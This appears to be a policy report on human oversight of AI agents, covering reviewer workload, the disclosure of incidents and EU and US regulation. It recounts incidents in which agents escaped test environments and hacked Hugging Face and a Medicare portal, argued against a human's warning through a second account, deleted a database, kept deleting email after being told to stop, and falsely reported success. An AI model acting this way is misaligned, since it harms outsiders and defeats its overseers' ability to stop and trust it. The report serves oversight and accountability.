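If a reviewer can concentrate on this work for five hours a day, the company needs four reviewers. With only one, each case gets a minute and a half. Nobody looks at the other 3,800 actions, so if 0.5 per cent of those are wrong, 19 errors a day get through, however careful the reviewers are.

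Now suppose that only two of the 200 escalated actions are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time and finishes sooner than one who checks each action. Reid and colleagues describe how, under these conditions, reviewers come to trust the system and stop forming their own view of each case. Repeated requests make approval a reflex, and reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to spot errors. Reid and colleagues draw on established research about human oversight but give no error rates for people who review AI agents, so a deployer has to measure how often its own reviewers make mistakes.

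Even a careful reviewer can begin to doubt a correct judgment when an agent disputes it. During AISI's test, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent disputed the warning and used a second account to back up its side. Demir, who didn't know both accounts belonged to an AI agent, began to doubt his warning, then ran the code in a sandbox and confirmed that it was malicious. This is a single case, but Demir had time to investigate, and a clerk with 90 seconds would not.

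Reid and colleagues propose several controls, including a limit on how many cases each reviewer handles. When the queue exceeds the limit, the company adds reviewers, slows the agents or pauses the less important ones. Sorting cases by risk also helps. If ordinary software can decide 120 of the 200 cases because they are minor and reversible, the remaining 80 take eight hours at six minutes each. The company could double the time for each case and still need only 16 hours of review.

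The sorting has to keep people involved in actions that cannot be undone. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how, in May, an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a live database and its backups. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber, quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, would require approval for all deletions, payments, access changes and messages to outsiders. Approving the pump company's 1,000 invoices a month, at six minutes each, would take 100 hours, or about five hours every working day. A payment limit, backed by a monitor that checks the payee and amount, takes much less staff time and leaves the reviewers free to check changes to the register.

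The company can test whether review works by planting errors. Suppose it adds ten false cases a day to the queue for 20 days, and reviewers catch 150 of the 200, a detection rate of 75 per cent, give or take six points. If they also caught 30 real errors in that time, the real total was probably about 30 / 0.75 = 40, so about ten got through. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. To make the test more realistic, Reid and colleagues suggest also using past cases that people have first examined with plenty of time, and comparing their findings with what reviewers catch at normal speed.

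Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access or reverse its actions. Payments are hard to reverse, so the pump company could hold each day's payments until the evening to give reviewers time to cancel them. A stop command should cut off the agent's credentials instead of sending it another message, because the agent may not obey the message. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting email after Yue told it to stop.

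### Whether a person must always be involved

US officials disagreed about constant human involvement at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. Rojas would give agents narrow permissions, monitor them continuously, and have them do the work and report back.

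If "in the loop" meant approving every action, the pump company would need 400 hours of review a day, or 50 people working eight hours each. Phogat's position is workable only if it means that a person sets the task, decides the important cases and can stop the agent. But Rojas's alternative depends on monitoring that works in time. AISI's agents began unsanctioned actions on 25 July, but its general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 28 July. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for monitoring, since an agent that has made a mistake may report that all went well. Cragg advises companies to check outcomes against logs that the agent can't alter.

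### Dividing the responsibility

The pump company paid for 200 valves and received 120 after the provider replaced the model, the company failed to retest its agent, and the supplier billed for goods it had not delivered. Each could blame the others. Reid and colleagues note that better logs help when the record is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to find. They don't help when several reasonable actions together caused the harm and no single step was decisive. A company should therefore decide beforehand which people answer for an agent, such as the system's owner or whoever approved it. Companies whose agents deal with each other should agree in advance who is liable and how to settle disputes.

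More parties can be involved in an agent incident than it seems. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The private firm Irregular had provided the test environment, which was supposed to be sealed but had a configuration error. OpenAI reported that its models had reached the internet in the same way when Irregular tested them.

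The configuration error explains only part of what happened. All three Claude models involved encountered signs that their targets were real. One identified the targets as real and continued. Another reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner. Irregular could answer for the environment, but only Anthropic could answer for how its models behaved outside it.

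### Who learned of the incidents, and when

The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. During an internal test in July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, told law enforcement and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was.

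OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw warning signs in late May, when it noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders who handled it did not know what those signs meant. They fixed the faults they had found, and the tests resumed. On 20 July OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents and then notified Hugging Face. The security researcher Zack Korman told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". The pump company could fail in the same way if a clerk corrected the agent's odd payments and never told the person who had approved the agent.

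OpenAI took much longer to report an earlier breach. On 19 June an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read personal information.

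| Incident | Who detected it | Whom the tester told |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | The agency that runs the portal, on 10 September |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, by 16 July, and OpenAI, on 19 July | Hugging Face, after making the connection on 20 July |
| Claude models and three organisations | Anthropic, in a review of past tests | The European Commission, before going public on 30 July |
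| AISI's test, 25–28 July | AISI, on 28 July | GitHub, the software platform involved, before going public on 4 August, and other affected parties |

The affected organisation learned of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened and 29 days after OpenAI had recorded the incident. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Hacking is a crime in Australia, and a government taskforce is examining whether the breach broke the law and whether that law suits AI agents. OpenAI says its models did things it had not intended, so the taskforce has to consider who, if anyone, commits an offence when no person meant the intrusion to happen.

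These incidents show that a test can affect outsiders who never agreed to it and who depend on the tester to tell them about it. Because the tests ran with reduced safeguards, the incidents don't show how often agents in ordinary use exceed their limits. OpenAI and AISI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an outside review. OpenAI also engaged Redwood Research and had the security firm CrowdStrike check its account of the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). Such reviews are useful, but in each case the organisation under review invited the reviewer.

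### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The most advanced providers must address risks such as cyber offences and AI acting outside human control. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before announcing their incidents. But the Commission's AI Office later judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. In October the office formally asked both companies for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

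In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it finds a breach of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but argued that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the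 EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources also argue that the incidents may amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The lawyers and the official disagree about whether a model comes under the Act through its sale or through its effects. The lawyers' reading gives laboratories a clear boundary, but it leaves the most capable models outside the rules if they do harm during testing, before they are sold. The official's reading would cover that harm, but a laboratory would have no duty under the Act until its containment had failed.

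### What public bodies ask of deployers and providers

Most public standards for agents are voluntary.

| Measure | Binding | Which of the three problems it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | No | Prompt injection, through research on security, and trust between agents, through shared protocols and identity |
| NIST's concept paper on agent identity, February 2026 | No | Part of trust between agents, namely which agent is acting and with what authority |
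| Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026 | No | Prompt injection, through narrow permissions and tracing where data came from |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026, from Australia's cyber agency and its Five Eyes partners | No | The damage from prompt injection, through controls on single agents |
| EU AI Act, powers over providers | Yes, for providers of general-purpose models | The security and behaviour of the provider's own model, but not directly the dealings between companies' agents |

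In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative with three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). None of them deals specifically with a model that changes after approval. The OpenID Foundation's submission on borrowed logins answered a related NIST request about security. David Soto, the security chief at Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". He wants existing rules to spell out what they require when an agent does the work. Trellix sells security products, but NIST was still collecting comments on the identity paper in April, which supports his description.

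Voluntary standards can later become mandatory in practice. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's standards to influence procurement requirements and the supervision of financial institutions. If a large customer required the pump company to follow them, the company would have to comply or lose that customer.

Reid and colleagues recommend the Singaporean framework and the cyber agencies' guidance for governing single agents. They also draw on the Singaporean framework for two practices that apply beyond single agents: managing agents in the same identity system as staff, and tagging data with its origin as it passes between agents, much as FIDES does within one agent.

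The AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models apply to the pump company's model provider, not to the company, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems probably don't cover an agent that pays invoices. So nobody requires the company to limit its reviewers' workload, test its agents together or repeat its tests after a model update.

### Why incident data are scarce

Better data would help the company decide which of these controls are worth their cost. But public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, miss the failures that companies don't disclose, and Reid and colleagues expect companies to keep withholding them for fear of harming their reputations. IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65 per cent of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that caused losses, disruption or exposure of data. If that is even roughly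 right, the public databases contain a tiny share of incidents. The survey doesn't give causes, though, so the pump company can't use it to decide whether to worry more about injected invoices or model updates.

Some incidents go unreported because nobody has noticed them. OpenAI and Anthropic found several of theirs only by searching old test runs. Providers can search their own tests, but privacy rules limit how much of their customers' work they may read. A deployer can read its own logs, but may not know that the model has changed.

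Regulators will receive some reports, because OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to report safety incidents. An overpayment for valves would not reach the AI Office that way. A national cyber agency or an industry body could collect such cases from deployers and remove the names before sharing them, which would reduce their fear of publicity. It would need staff who read the reports promptly, as the Medicare email showed. Each report would need to record the exact model version, the text the agent had read, the agent's permissions, any other agents involved and whether a person had approved the action. Without those details, nobody could tell whether an injection, a model update or another agent had caused the loss.
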